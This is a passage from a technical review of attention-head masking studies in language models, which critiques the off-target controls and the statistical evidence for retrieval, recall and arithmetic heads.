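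Wu and colleagues then tested Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, on more ordinary tasks. It had to answer questions about news articles too recent to be in its training data. Masking retrieval heads lowered its F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another. Masking random heads made no significant difference.

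They also tested the model on MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), MuSiQue (questions that require combining several facts) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). When the model gave only the answer, masking either retrieval heads or random heads hardly affected its scores. When it reasoned step by step first (chain-of-thought), masking retrieval heads lowered its scores considerably, and it often overlooked important information in the question.

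Asking the same questions with and without written reasoning is a good control for subject matter. Wu and colleagues suggest that the answer-only scores held up because the model was drawing on knowledge stored in its feed-forward layers. That explanation suits MMLU better than GSM8K, where the numbers are in the prompt and the model has to read them whether or not it writes out its reasoning. Written reasoning is also more fragile than an answer-only response, which has few tokens to get wrong, because it may run to hundreds of tokens and a mistake at any of them can spoil the answer. The result shows that retrieval heads matter to chain-of-thought reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that they matter less to anything else.

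### Retrieval heads and random heads on the same tasks

In a larger comparison, Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, ranked the heads of Llama 3 8B by retrieval score and masked the top 10, 20 and so on up to 100. They also masked the same numbers of random heads, repeating the random draws to measure how much the results varied. Some tasks supplied a document that contained the answer. Others were "closed-book", so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, came in both forms. In NQ-Swap, the document has a different name in place of the true answer, and the model should give that name.

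The table gives some of their scores. All are percentages of correct answers except the XSum row, which shows how factually consistent the model's summaries of news articles are. The ± figures are standard deviations across random draws.

| Task | No masking | 10 retrieval heads | 10 random heads | 100 retrieval heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, with document | 69.7 | 64.3 | 69.5 ± 0.5 | 56.6 | 66.5 ± 0.9 |
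| NQ-Swap, with document | 60.6 | 42.9 | 61.4 ± 0.2 | 39.0 | 54.7 ± 5.3 |
| XSum, with document | 47.6 | 36.6 | 44.5 ± 4.9 | 17.1 | 28.5 ± 9.3 |
| MuSiQue, with documents, chain-of-thought | 69.8 | 59.9 | 69.7 ± 1.8 | 23.3 | 44.8 ± 9.2 |
| NQ-Open, closed-book | 29.0 | 28.8 | 29.3 ± 0.1 | 26.3 | 24.0 ± 1.8 |
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 ± 0.0 | 52.6 | 47.0 ± 5.2 |
| PopQA, closed-book | 26.6 | 25.8 | 26.0 ± 0.2 | 23.3 | 24.1 ± 0.8 |
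| MuSiQue, closed-book, chain-of-thought | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 ± 0.4 | 7.3 | 7.4 ± 2.0 |

Masking ten retrieval heads lowered the model's scores by 5 to 18 points on the tasks with documents and by less than one point on the closed-book tasks. Masking ten random heads had little effect on anything except perhaps the summaries.

On NQ-Open, masking 100 retrieval heads lowered accuracy by 13.1 points with the document and 2.8 without it. Masking 100 random heads lowered it by 3.1 points with the document and 5.1 without it. Retrieval heads therefore mattered more than random heads when the model had the document, and less when it did not. Damage to a single shared resource could not produce this reversal. However, the result without the document is uncertain, because the gap of 2.3 points between the two kinds of masking is not much larger than the standard deviation of 1.8, and the order is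 reversed on PopQA.

Gema and colleagues summarise each series of scores with a correlation between the number of heads masked and performance. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, not how steeply the line falls, so a stronger correlation does not mean that masking did more damage. On NQ-Swap the correlation is −0.64 for retrieval heads and −0.94 for random heads, although masking random heads did much less damage. Masking the first ten retrieval heads lowered the score by 17.7 points and masking the next 90 lowered it by only 3.9 more, while the damage from random masking was spread more evenly. On closed-book TriviaQA the two correlations are nearly identical, at −0.98 and −0.97, although masking 100 random heads did more than twice as much damage as masking 100 retrieval heads.

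The retrieval scores help explain the step. The top head in this model scores 0.94, the tenth 0.44 and the fiftieth only 0.09, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.1. Later in each series, Gema and colleagues were masking heads that rarely copy anything. The random sets also become less reliable as they grow. With 50 random heads masked, the XSum score averaged 32.3 with a standard deviation of 14.7, so a random set could easily lower the score more than the top 50 retrieval heads, which left it at 26.0.

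The MuSiQue results qualify the claim that chain-of-thought reasoning depends on retrieval heads. With supporting documents in the prompt, masking the top 20 retrieval heads reduced the chain-of-thought score to 57.9%, slightly below the unmasked model's score without chain-of-thought (58.8%). Without documents, masking 100 retrieval heads halved the chain-of-thought score, but so did masking 100 random heads. In this experiment, retrieval heads had a special role in reasoning only when the prompt included documents. We can learn little from the test without documents or chain-of-thought, because the unmasked model answered only 7.4% of the questions correctly and its score could not fall much further.

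Masking heads can improve a model's score on some tasks. MemoTrap tests whether a model will follow an instruction that conflicts with a phrase it has memorised. Masking 100 random heads raised accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7%, perhaps because it weakened the model's recall of memorised phrases more than its ability to follow instructions. Such a task is a poor off-target control because a steady score could result from two opposite effects cancelling out.

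### Using the masked model as a bad example

Gema and colleagues had a practical reason for masking retrieval heads. DeCoRe runs the normal model and the masked model side by side and favours tokens that the normal model finds likely and the masked model does not:

$$p(x_t) \propto \exp\left[(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{normal}}(x_t) - \alpha \log p_{\text{masked}}(x_t)\right]$$

The weight $\alpha$ increases when the normal model is uncertain. In Llama 3 8B, the method raised accuracy on NQ-Swap from 60.6% to 66.1% but left TriviaQA almost unchanged, at 56.4% compared with 56.6%. It helped most on tasks where masking retrieval heads had done the most harm, as expected if masking mainly impaired the model's use of the prompt.

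In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Youmi Ma and Naoaki Okazaki apply the same idea to training. Their method, RetMask, generates two responses to each instruction, one from the normal model and one from a copy with its retrieval heads masked. It then trains the model to prefer the first. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, with inputs of 128,000 tokens:

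| Source of the rejected responses | HELMET average | Passage re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.40 | 13.73 |
| Copy with random heads masked | 47.04 | 10.79 |
| Copy with non-retrieval heads masked | 47.19 | 11.38 |
| Smaller model | 47.53 | 13.44 |
| Copy with retrieval heads masked | 48.68 | 18.16 |

RetMask did best on average, and its advantage was largest on tasks that require referring back to particular passages, such as sorting them by relevance. Its training examples were short, with prompts averaging 64 tokens, so the improvement did not come simply from practice on long documents. Performance on mathematics, coding and general knowledge did not decline.

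This is indirect evidence about the heads, because the training can change any part of the model. The comparison with random masking is also somewhat unfair, because removing random heads may barely alter a response, and a model cannot learn much from two nearly identical responses. The smaller model is a better control because it is worse in general, and using its responses produced about half of RetMask's gain. The result was less clear for Qwen3-8B, where RetMask raised the 128,000-token average from 44.73 to 45.62 but random masking raised it to 45.86.

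### Heads that write the answer

DeCoRe and RetMask both rely on the original retrieval score, which detects only literal copying. In 2026, Gema and colleagues proposed Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), which also accounts for what a head writes. Their study is the most thorough test so far of how masking one set of heads affects several off-target tasks.

At each step, LOCOS takes what a head adds to the correct token's logit by reading the needle and subtracts what it adds by reading an equal length of other text. In the paper's example, a 12-token needle sits in a 3,000-token text. A head adds 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki" by reading the needle and 58.3 by reading everything else. Scaled to 12 tokens, the 58.3 becomes $58.3 \times 12/2988 \approx 0.23$, so the score for that step is about 4.5. The subtraction removes contributions that a head makes whatever text it reads, for instance by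 favouring common words. The final score is the average over all steps at which the model produced a correct answer token.

Gema and colleagues scored the heads of six models: Qwen3 in three sizes (8B, 14B and 32B), Gemma 3 in two (12B and 27B) and OLMo 3.1 32B. They used NoLiMa, the needle test in which the question shares little wording with the needle, with texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They then masked up to 50 heads and tested the models on 800 fresh examples. For Qwen3-8B the results with 50 heads masked were:

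| Heads masked | NoLiMa ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top heads by LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Top heads by a version of LOCOS that uses only attention | 0.148 |
| Top heads by the original retrieval score | 0.292 |
| Top heads by the original score, computed on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Masking up to 50 random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Masking the top 50 LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in the sixth, Qwen3-32B.

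The original retrieval score works poorly here because a model rarely copies its NoLiMa answer from the word it attends to. The best head's score falls from 0.97 on ordinary needles to 0.03 on NoLiMa. Including what a head writes in the score helped in most models, but not all. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, masking 20 heads chosen by the attention-only version reduced ROUGE-L to 0.118, while masking 20 LOCOS heads reduced it only to 0.369.

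### Is the result circular?

LOCOS selects heads that push the model towards the right answer, so masking them might lower the score even if they had nothing to do with retrieval. To check this, Gema and colleagues masked the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they interpret as heads that also push strongly towards the answer, but from positions outside the needle. Masking these heads lowered the score no more than masking random heads did, which suggests that pushing towards the answer is not enough to make a head important to the score.

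A head can also get a negative score by reading the needle and suppressing the correct answer, because the needle's contribution is then negative. This weakens the control, and Gema and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that such heads get negative scores. Removing them should help the model, so a bottom 50 that contained many of them would not test the circularity objection.

Two other results are stronger evidence against the objection. The attention-only version never uses the direction of the correct answer, yet masking its top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B still lowered the NoLiMa score by almost two-thirds. Masking the top 50 LOCOS heads in the same model also lowered accuracy on two benchmarks that were not used to choose the heads, from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. In BABILong, the model has to track objects as characters carry them from room to room. Across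 both benchmarks and all six models, LOCOS masking lowered accuracy by at least 0.10 in eight of twelve cases, while accuracy under random masking stayed within 0.05 of the baseline in eleven.

On MuSiQue, however, masking heads chosen by the original retrieval score reduced performance more than masking those chosen by LOCOS in the Gemma models and OLMo. Gema and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's mix of literal copying and interpretation.

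### Easy questions as controls

When the LOCOS heads were masked, average accuracy on the three off-target tests (cities and countries, well-known facts, and simple sums) stayed near baseline. LOCOS also produced the highest dissociation score of the four selection methods in every model. The masked heads are therefore unlikely to be universal heads like those Bair and colleagues found.

But the city and arithmetic questions are very easy. "What is 47 + 23?" is only a few words long, while a NoLiMa question follows thousands of tokens of irrelevant text, and Qwen3-8B usually answers it wrongly even with no heads masked. Masking heads that generally help the model handle long texts or difficult questions could produce the same contrast. Putting the city and arithmetic questions after 5,000 tokens of irrelevant text would make the comparison closer. If accuracy on them still held up under masking,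 prompt length could not explain the difference.

The random control also has a weakness. In Qwen3-8B, the random heads came from the whole model, whereas the ten groups of heads with the highest LOCOS scores (heads in a group share keys and values) all lie in layers 29 to 34 of 36. Random heads from those layers would have made a fairer comparison.

Gema and colleagues also masked the same LOCOS heads on a task closer to the target function, the ordinary needle test, where the model can copy the answer word for word. Scores fell in five of the six models, though less steeply than on NoLiMa, so the heads are not specific to non-literal retrieval. Gema and colleagues suggest that some of the heads serve both kinds of retrieval and others serve only the non-literal kind. A simpler explanation that fits the same curves is that all the heads serve both kinds, and NoLiMa scores fall first because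 that test is harder. Deciding between these explanations would take a second set of heads whose removal hurts literal retrieval more than removing the LOCOS heads does.

### General benchmarks as off-target tasks

Other studies use standard benchmarks to check that masking leaves a model's other abilities intact. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, looked for heads that give a model's answers a persona, such as a humorous, sycophantic or evil one. They compared each head's average output under prompts that did and did not call for the persona, and picked the heads that contributed most to the difference. In Qwen2.5 7B, heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20 stood out for all six personas they tried.

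Izawa and colleagues then prompted the model to adopt a persona and masked the high-scoring heads in several layers, one after another. Another language model's ratings of the persona fell sharply, while masking random heads had no such effect. MMLU scores and coherence ratings held steady. Scores on an instruction-following test also held steady, at least until the masking went beyond layers 20 and 15. Izawa and colleagues conclude that the heads govern style separately from factual knowledge and instruction-following.

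The steady MMLU score is weak evidence that masking did no wider harm. In another experiment, Izawa and colleagues added a persona vector to the residual stream at increasing strengths, without masking any heads. At high strengths the model's writing became incoherent, yet its MMLU score changed by no more than 0.5% for all but one persona. MMLU can therefore miss severe damage to a model's writing, so the coherence ratings are better evidence.

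Bair and colleagues provide enough data to check how fragile their tasks are. They masked five heads selected for their effect on GSM8K and measured accuracy on GSM8K, on a separate arithmetic benchmark, and on four general ones: HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), ARC Challenge (school science) and MMLU. They also masked five random heads. These are the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

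| Heads masked | GSM8K | Arithmetic | Average of general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five mathematics heads | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Five random heads | −6.0 | +0.9 | −1.1 |

The second row suggests that GSM8K is more fragile than the general benchmarks, although the random draws varied so much that the difference could be noise. On GSM8K alone, a sceptic could argue that the mathematics heads seem special partly because the test is fragile. The arithmetic results answer this objection better than extra benchmarks would. Random masking did not lower arithmetic scores at all, while masking the mathematics heads lowered them by 60 points. Bair and colleagues also score arithmetic the same way as the general benchmarks, from the likelihoods that the model assigns to the answers. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros gave similar results, with drops of 55.4 points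 on arithmetic and 1.0 on the general benchmarks.

The search sometimes returns universal heads, which Bair and colleagues remove before measuring the effect on general benchmarks. This filtering makes the heads look more selective than those from an unfiltered search. The results therefore show that selective sets of heads exist, but not that the heads that matter most to mathematics are usually selective.

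Even a selective effect may reflect something other than the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. Bair and colleagues also searched for heads that matter to WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, masking a single head reduced WMDP accuracy almost to the 25% expected from guessing, while average performance on HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC Challenge held up. Accuracy on MMLU also fell almost to chance, although most MMLU questions have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Bair and colleagues conclude that the head probably serves a particular format, multiple-choice questions that test knowledge. If they had used only the other three off-target tasks, the head would have appeared specific to hazardous knowledge.

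## Swapping retrieval heads and knowledge-recall heads

The second row of the two-by-two table requires heads chosen for a second function. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma and colleagues find heads for retrieval and for knowledge recall in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, then mask each set and test the model on both functions. Qwen shows a double dissociation. In Llama, the result for recall depends on how the answers are scored.

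### Questions divided into steps

The test questions come from CogQA, which Ma and colleagues built from five existing datasets. They took 150 questions from each: two sets of mathematics problems, one of common-sense questions, one of factual claims to check, and one that asks whether one sentence follows from another. After GPT-4o had split and labelled the questions, three annotators rejected those whose steps made little sense, which left 570 of the 750, and corrected labels they thought were wrong. One question asks for the price of an $80 newspaper subscription after a 45% discount:

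| Step | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Find the normal price | $80 | Retrieval |
| Find the discount rate | 45% | Retrieval |
| Work out the discount in dollars | $36 | Mathematical calculation |
| Work out the discounted price | $44 | Mathematical calculation |

The model answers one step at a time. Each prompt contains instructions, the main question, the earlier steps with their answers, and the new subquestion. The prompt for calculating the discount therefore states the price and the rate twice.

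Some steps labelled as knowledge recall don't clearly depend on the model's memory. One example from Ma and colleagues does, because the model has to supply the formula for expressing one number as a percentage of another. But in another example, the main question asks what every person talks out of and offers five options, including "mouth". A recall step then asks which part of the body people use for verbal communication. The model may know the answer, but it could also pick it from the list. A third example asks whether a surfboarder catching waves must be in the water. The recall step asks what a surfboarder needs in order to catch waves, and its answer, being in the water, is already in the main question.

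### From a probe to a set of heads

To find the heads for each function, Ma and colleagues trained a probe to predict the labels from the heads' outputs. They averaged each head's output over the five answer tokens that another language model selected as most important, then appended the average output of the head's layer. The probe was right on 83.7% of held-out subquestions for Llama and 84.7% for Qwen.

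Sorting the heads' importance scores, which come from the probe's gradients, from highest to lowest gives a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. Ma and colleagues kept the heads before the bend, or elbow, in this curve:

| Model | Total heads | Retrieval heads | Recall heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 118 | 105 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 115 | 119 |

The masked sets are large. Ma and colleagues describe the important heads as sparse and count only about 66 of Llama's heads (6.45%) as having a notable retrieval score. The elbow rule selects 118 retrieval heads for masking, so over 40% of them fall below that level.

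The cut-off matters because masking a smaller set of heads already impairs retrieval considerably. Llama's retrieval score was 46% with only the top 30 retrieval heads masked, compared with 8% with all 118 masked. Ma and colleagues swapped retrieval and recall heads only with the full sets. Comparing the top 30 heads for each function would have left out many heads that only weakly fit either label.

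The heads were masked by multiplying their values by 0.001. As with zero masking, some of the damage may therefore come from misleading signals to later layers rather than from lost information.

### "Accuracy" as agreement with the unmasked model

Ma and colleagues report two scores that compare the masked model's answer with the answer the same model gave before masking, so neither score is the share of correct answers. An answer counts as "unaffected" if its BLEU score is above 0.8, its ROUGE score is above 0.6, or its semantic similarity is above 0.6. BLEU and ROUGE measure shared wording, and semantic similarity is meant to capture shared meaning. "Accuracy" is the percentage of answers that count as unaffected.

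The unmasked model would therefore score 100% even if many of its answers were wrong, and masking that corrected a wrong answer could lower the score. A wrong number could also pass the similarity test, since "$36" and "$38" are similar strings with similar meanings. This makes agreement a doubtful measure for arithmetic in particular.

The second score, COMET, comes from a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. It reflects partial resemblance, whereas accuracy counts each answer as either unaffected or not. A translation metric is an odd choice for one-word answers such as "Mouth", but COMET can detect differences between answers that fall on the same side of the accuracy threshold.

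### The four conditions

These are the results for both models. Lower scores mean that masking changed the answers more.

| Model | Heads masked | Retrieval accuracy | Recall accuracy | Retrieval COMET | Recall COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 84.71 | 83.84 | 90.83 | 87.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Retrieval | 8.24 | 33.33 | 44.96 | 72.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Recall | 75.29 | 38.38 | 86.79 | 56.93 |
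| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.29 | 53.54 | 92.81 | 89.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38.24 | 57.58 | 59.19 | 79.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71.18 | 30.30 | 83.31 | 64.81 |

Each head-set contrast is one masked score minus the other. In Llama, for example, the accuracy contrast is $75.29-8.24=67.05$ points on retrieval and $33.33-38.38=-5.05$ points on recall. Task contrasts also depend on the unmasked scores. Unmasked accuracy is 100 on both tasks, and the COMET figures below assume that the unmasked scores are equal.

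| Contrast, in points | Llama accuracy | Llama COMET | Qwen accuracy | Qwen COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-set contrast on retrieval | 67.1 | 41.8 | 32.9 | 24.1 |
| Head-set contrast on recall | −5.1 | 15.1 | 27.3 | 14.5 |
| Task contrast for retrieval heads | 25.1 | 27.1 | 19.3 | 20.1 |
| Task contrast for recall heads | 36.9 | 29.9 | 40.9 | 18.5 |

In every comparison for Qwen, masking retrieval heads hurts retrieval more than masking recall heads does, and masking recall heads hurts recall more than masking retrieval heads does. Llama's COMET scores show the same pattern. In Llama's accuracy scores, however, masking retrieval heads hurts recall slightly more than masking recall heads does. This result does not fit Ma and colleagues' claim that masking the corresponding heads causes a significantly larger drop than masking others.

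Both task contrasts are positive for Llama, but a single shared resource could still produce its accuracy scores. Retrieval accuracy falls from 85% with random heads masked to 75% with recall heads masked and 8% with retrieval heads masked. Recall accuracy falls in the same order, from 84% to 38% to 33%, as it would if each condition removed more of the same resource. Recall would have to be sensitive to the first losses, while retrieval would have to change little at first and then drop sharply. A single resource cannot explain Qwen's scores, because accuracy on each task is lower with that task's own heads masked than with the other task's heads masked.

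An average dissociation score would also hide the difference. The formula that Li, Wang and colleagues used for AG's News and QNLI gives an average of 30.1% for Qwen and 31.0% for Llama. Llama's average is slightly higher because its large contrast on retrieval outweighs its negative contrast on recall.

Comparison with random-head masking shows how much masking one type of head affects the other function. In Qwen, masking retrieval heads left recall accuracy a little higher than masking random heads did, but in Llama it left recall accuracy 50 points lower. Masking recall heads lowered retrieval accuracy by only 9 points more than random masking in Llama and 4 points more in Qwen.

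Random masking sometimes had a larger effect than Ma and colleagues suggest. It changed nearly half of Qwen's recall answers and about 80% of its answers to logical-reasoning questions. In Yi-1.5-6B, another of the six models they tested, recall accuracy was 41.4% after masking the recall heads and 38.4% after masking random heads. So the probe did not find heads with a distinctive effect on recall in every model. They ran the swap only on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

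### A difference of five questions

The percentages in the table suggest how many questions each score covers. Every retrieval percentage corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 170, and every recall percentage to a whole number out of 99. For example, 84.71% is 144 out of 170, and 83.84% is 83 out of 99. The same reasoning gives about 660 questions across all eight functions, close to the 680 in the fifth of CogQA held out from the probe's training.

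On this inference, 38 of Llama's 99 recall answers were unaffected with recall heads masked and 33 with retrieval heads masked, a difference of five questions. Treating the two conditions as independent samples gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.384\times0.616}{99}+\frac{0.333\times0.667}{99}}\approx 0.068$$

or 6.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the contrast runs from about −18 to +8 points.

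Both conditions use the same questions, so the samples are not independent. A paired test would count the questions on which the two conditions disagree. Running it would require the individual results, but the totals are enough to show that the difference could not be significant at the usual 5% level on this test. The clearest possible pattern would be five questions unaffected only with recall heads masked, and none unaffected only with retrieval heads masked. If each of the five were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would have a probability of $2\times(1/2)^5=0.0625$. More disagreements with the same net difference would make the evidence weaker.

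Llama's accuracy scores therefore do not show whether retrieval heads or recall heads matter more to recall. A double dissociation requires evidence that recall heads matter more.

The evidence for a difference on recall is much stronger for Qwen. The scores correspond to 57 unaffected answers with retrieval heads masked and 30 with recall heads masked, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 14 to 41 points. A paired test would give a p-value of about 0.005 even in the least favourable case, where no answer is unaffected by both kinds of masking. The difference on retrieval is even larger in both models.

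These calculations treat the questions as independent, but several steps can come from one main question, and CogQA contains some duplicated main questions, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The calculations also leave out variation between random sets of heads and between training runs of the probe. Ma and colleagues report no error bars or significance tests, and answered a conference checklist question about them with "We believe that our experiment does not require this."

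### Why retrieval heads could matter to recall

Llama's recall scores need an explanation even if the five-question difference is noise. Masking retrieval heads changed about two-thirds of its recall answers, whereas masking random heads changed about one-sixth, so at least some of the retrieval heads affected how it answered these questions.

Recall still requires a model to read the question. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) blocked attention from the last position of a prompt to the words that name the subject and the relation, such as a country and "capital". Doing so in layers 10 to 20 caused large drops in factual recall. Ma and colleagues found Llama's retrieval heads mainly in the middle layers, so masking them could stop the model from reading which fact it has to recall.

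Models do not seem to need these heads much to read a short question, though. In DeCoRe, masking 100 retrieval heads of Llama 3 8B lowered accuracy on closed-book trivia by only four points. Gema and colleagues likewise found that other models could still answer simple factual questions after losing up to 50 LOCOS heads. CogQA is more demanding because the subquestion comes after instructions, a main question and earlier answers, and sometimes the prompt also contains the answer. A model might try to answer such a question by searching the prompt.

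A researcher could easily test this explanation by separating the recall questions whose answers appear in the prompt from those whose answers do not. If masking retrieval heads mainly affected the first group, the damage would come from questions that were labelled as recall but relied on retrieval. If it affected both groups equally, the labels would not be the main problem.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that giving each subquestion one label is a simplification, since real reasoning may use several functions at once, and that one head may serve several functions. *Attention in Space* (2026), a later study with the same general method, allows several labels for each subquestion.

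The labels cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen answered the same questions and its recall accuracy did not fall more than it did under random masking. The difference may lie in how thoroughly masking disabled retrieval. Masking left 38% of Qwen's retrieval answers unaffected but only 8% of Llama's, so Qwen may have kept enough retrieval ability to read the recall questions.

Another possibility is that the two sets share heads. The published head counts do not include the overlap. If the sets were random, the expected number of shared heads in Llama would be

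$$\frac{118\times105}{1024}\approx12$$

and it would also be about 12 in Qwen. Real sets may overlap more. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compares heads that carry information about a task in questions answered from the prompt and in questions answered from memory. Among the top 10% of heads for each, 15.7% were the same in Llama 3.2 1B and 21.2% in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Chance would give about 10%. These are smaller models and a different way of choosing heads, but they show that sets for the two kinds of question can overlap by more than chance.

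Heads shared by both sets could explain Llama's results only if they mattered much more to recall than to retrieval. Masking the recall set also masks all the shared heads, yet it left 75% of retrieval answers unaffected. Losing the shared heads therefore cannot explain why retrieval collapsed when the retrieval set was masked, unless the rest of the model compensated for the loss in only one of the two conditions. The loss could still explain some of the damage to recall, in which case the probe would have put a group of recall heads in the retrieval set.

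A floor on recall accuracy would explain why accuracy and COMET disagree. Suppose about a third of Llama's recall answers are so easy that almost no masking changes them. Masking either set of heads might then change all the other answers, leaving accuracy about the same in both cases. COMET could still show that masking recall heads moved the answers further from the original. Masking recall heads in Yi-1.5-9B brought recall accuracy down to 9%, so the test has no general floor near one third, but the floor may differ between models.

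*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast between Qwen and Llama. The researchers sorted heads into three roles in short true-or-false logic problems: retrieving facts, passing information along, and marking the boundaries between clauses. In Qwen3, masking the boundary heads did less damage than masking either of the other two kinds. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 60.2% on one version of the problems before any heads were masked. Its accuracy dropped to about 55% with eight heads masked and stayed there with 64 masked, so the experiment could not separate the roles. The flat score may mean that the model was giving one answer to nearly every question. This is a clearer floor effect than Llama's recall score on CogQA, and it shows that similar scores after masking two sets of heads need not mean that the sets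 have the same function.

### Tests scored for correct answers

Ma and colleagues also tested some models on two tasks scored for correct answers, 100 problems from GSM8K and 49 questions whose answers appear in a paragraph. These results do not depend on resemblance to the unmasked model's output:

| Model | GSM8K, no masking | GSM8K, mathematics heads masked | Paragraph questions, no masking | Paragraph questions, retrieval heads masked |
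|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 38% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 34% | 57.1% | 14.3% |

Each set of heads matters to its own task. But the table does not report how masking the retrieval heads affects GSM8K or how masking the mathematics heads affects the paragraph questions, so it cannot show specialisation. Ma and colleagues say that retrieval and language remained largely unaffected when the mathematics heads were masked, and illustrate this with a single answer. The model coherently explains how to solve two equations but calculates $4\times27$ as 100. This fits damage to arithmetic, but one example cannot replace scores on a second task.

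Ma and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention, pushing heads' outputs in the direction associated with correct answers. Pushing Llama's mathematics heads raised its GSM8K score from 82% to 84%, and so did pushing its semantic-understanding heads. They interpret this as cooperation between functions. A two-point gain is too small to support much interpretation, and the equal gains are no evidence that mathematics depends more on its own heads.

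### When one step depends on another

A different experiment in *Cognitive Mirrors* caused the most damage across functions. Ma and colleagues masked Llama's retrieval heads throughout a chain of subquestions and fed the model's earlier answers into later steps. Accuracy fell to zero on mathematical calculation, inference, logical reasoning and decision-making. They take this as evidence of a hierarchy in which functions such as retrieval support more complex ones.

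Masking retrieval heads can change the answers to arithmetic steps even if those heads do no arithmetic, as the newspaper question shows. Suppose the masked model misreads the normal price as $60. It then correctly calculates 45% of $60 as $27 and subtracts to get $33. The original answers were $36 and $44, so both new answers may count as affected even though the arithmetic is correct.

Masking retrieval heads could lower the arithmetic score for two reasons. The arithmetic step may fail because it receives a wrong result from an earlier step, or retrieval and arithmetic may use some of the same heads. Giving the model the correct price and discount rate can distinguish these explanations. It should restore the arithmetic if the only problem was a wrong earlier answer, but not if the masked heads take part in the calculation.

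A wrong number in a model's written reasoning can cause errors in later steps even when no heads are masked. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment that changed numbers in the written reasoning of Gemma 2 9B. On multistep arithmetic, the error carried through to the final answer in 64.5% to 68.1% of cases, depending on how the numbers were changed. On GSM8K, it did so in only 5.9% to 8.6%. Adding one to a number had about the same effect as more than doubling it, so the size of the error does not explain the difference between the tasks.

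A model that makes an error on a GSM8K problem may be able to recover by going back to the numbers in the question. Masking retrieval heads could both cause the first error and prevent this recovery. CogQA's prompt also tells the model to base its reasoning on the earlier steps, which may make it less likely to correct them. These conditions make errors more likely to spread, but they do not prove that spreading errors account for every zero in the experiment.

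The effect of an error also depends on its position in the chain. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), a wrong number lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 14.6% at the second step of a GSM8K solution and by 51.7% at the last of four steps. Masking studies should therefore compare functions at similar positions. If retrieval usually comes early and arithmetic late, their scores differ partly because of position.

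Arithmetic can also need retrieval within a single step. Supplying correct answers to the earlier steps removes the errors passed on from them, but the model still has to read "$80" and "45%" from the prompt before multiplying them. A better test of whether arithmetic and retrieval share heads would use bare sums with no story or earlier steps. When Gema and colleagues masked LOCOS heads, accuracy on such sums stayed near its starting level, so retrieval heads in those models seem to contribute little to simple addition and subtraction.

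Heads that contribute to step-by-step reasoning may do more than calculate. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) studied Qwen2.5-0.5B on short mathematical word problems. They copied head outputs from runs with written reasoning into runs without it, and selected the heads that moved the model towards its step-by-step behaviour. Masking these heads disrupted the course of the reasoning, the link between the reasoning and the answer, and the production of numbers. Any of these disruptions could reduce the number of correct answers, so an overall drop would not show that the heads perform calculations.

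Scoring the step where the masked heads should act makes the result easier to interpret. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tests whether a model retrieves the right next item while reasoning over a long list and, in a second experiment, whether it gives the right final answer without written reasoning. Before masking, the two models tested retrieved the right next item 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the task, but gave the right final answer only 13% to 29% of the time. The second experiment separated selected heads from random ones less consistently, partly because the scores had little room to fall. The researchers caution against comparing the experiments directly, since they used different inputs and masked heads for different lengths of time.

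For CogQA, the decisive comparison would keep the retrieval heads masked on the arithmetic steps and change only the earlier answers given to the model. It would receive either the answers it produced with those heads masked or the correct ones. The difference between the two arithmetic scores would measure how much errors in earlier steps lower accuracy. Any drop in accuracy that remained with correct answers would come from reading the current prompt or from the calculation, and masking the same heads on bare sums would help to tell these apart.

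## Comparing many functions in one table

A two-by-two table compares each function's heads with only one other set. If masking retrieval heads hurts retrieval more than masking recall heads does, the reason may simply be that masking the recall heads has little effect on any task. Masking arithmetic heads might hurt retrieval even more than masking retrieval heads does. A full matrix tests every set of heads on every task, so with five functions it contains 25 performance drops. Each column covers one task, and its diagonal entry, which comes from masking that task's own heads, can be compared with the four other entries. The off-diagonal entries also help to identify tasks that are easily disrupted and heads that matter to every task.

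### Five tasks in BERT

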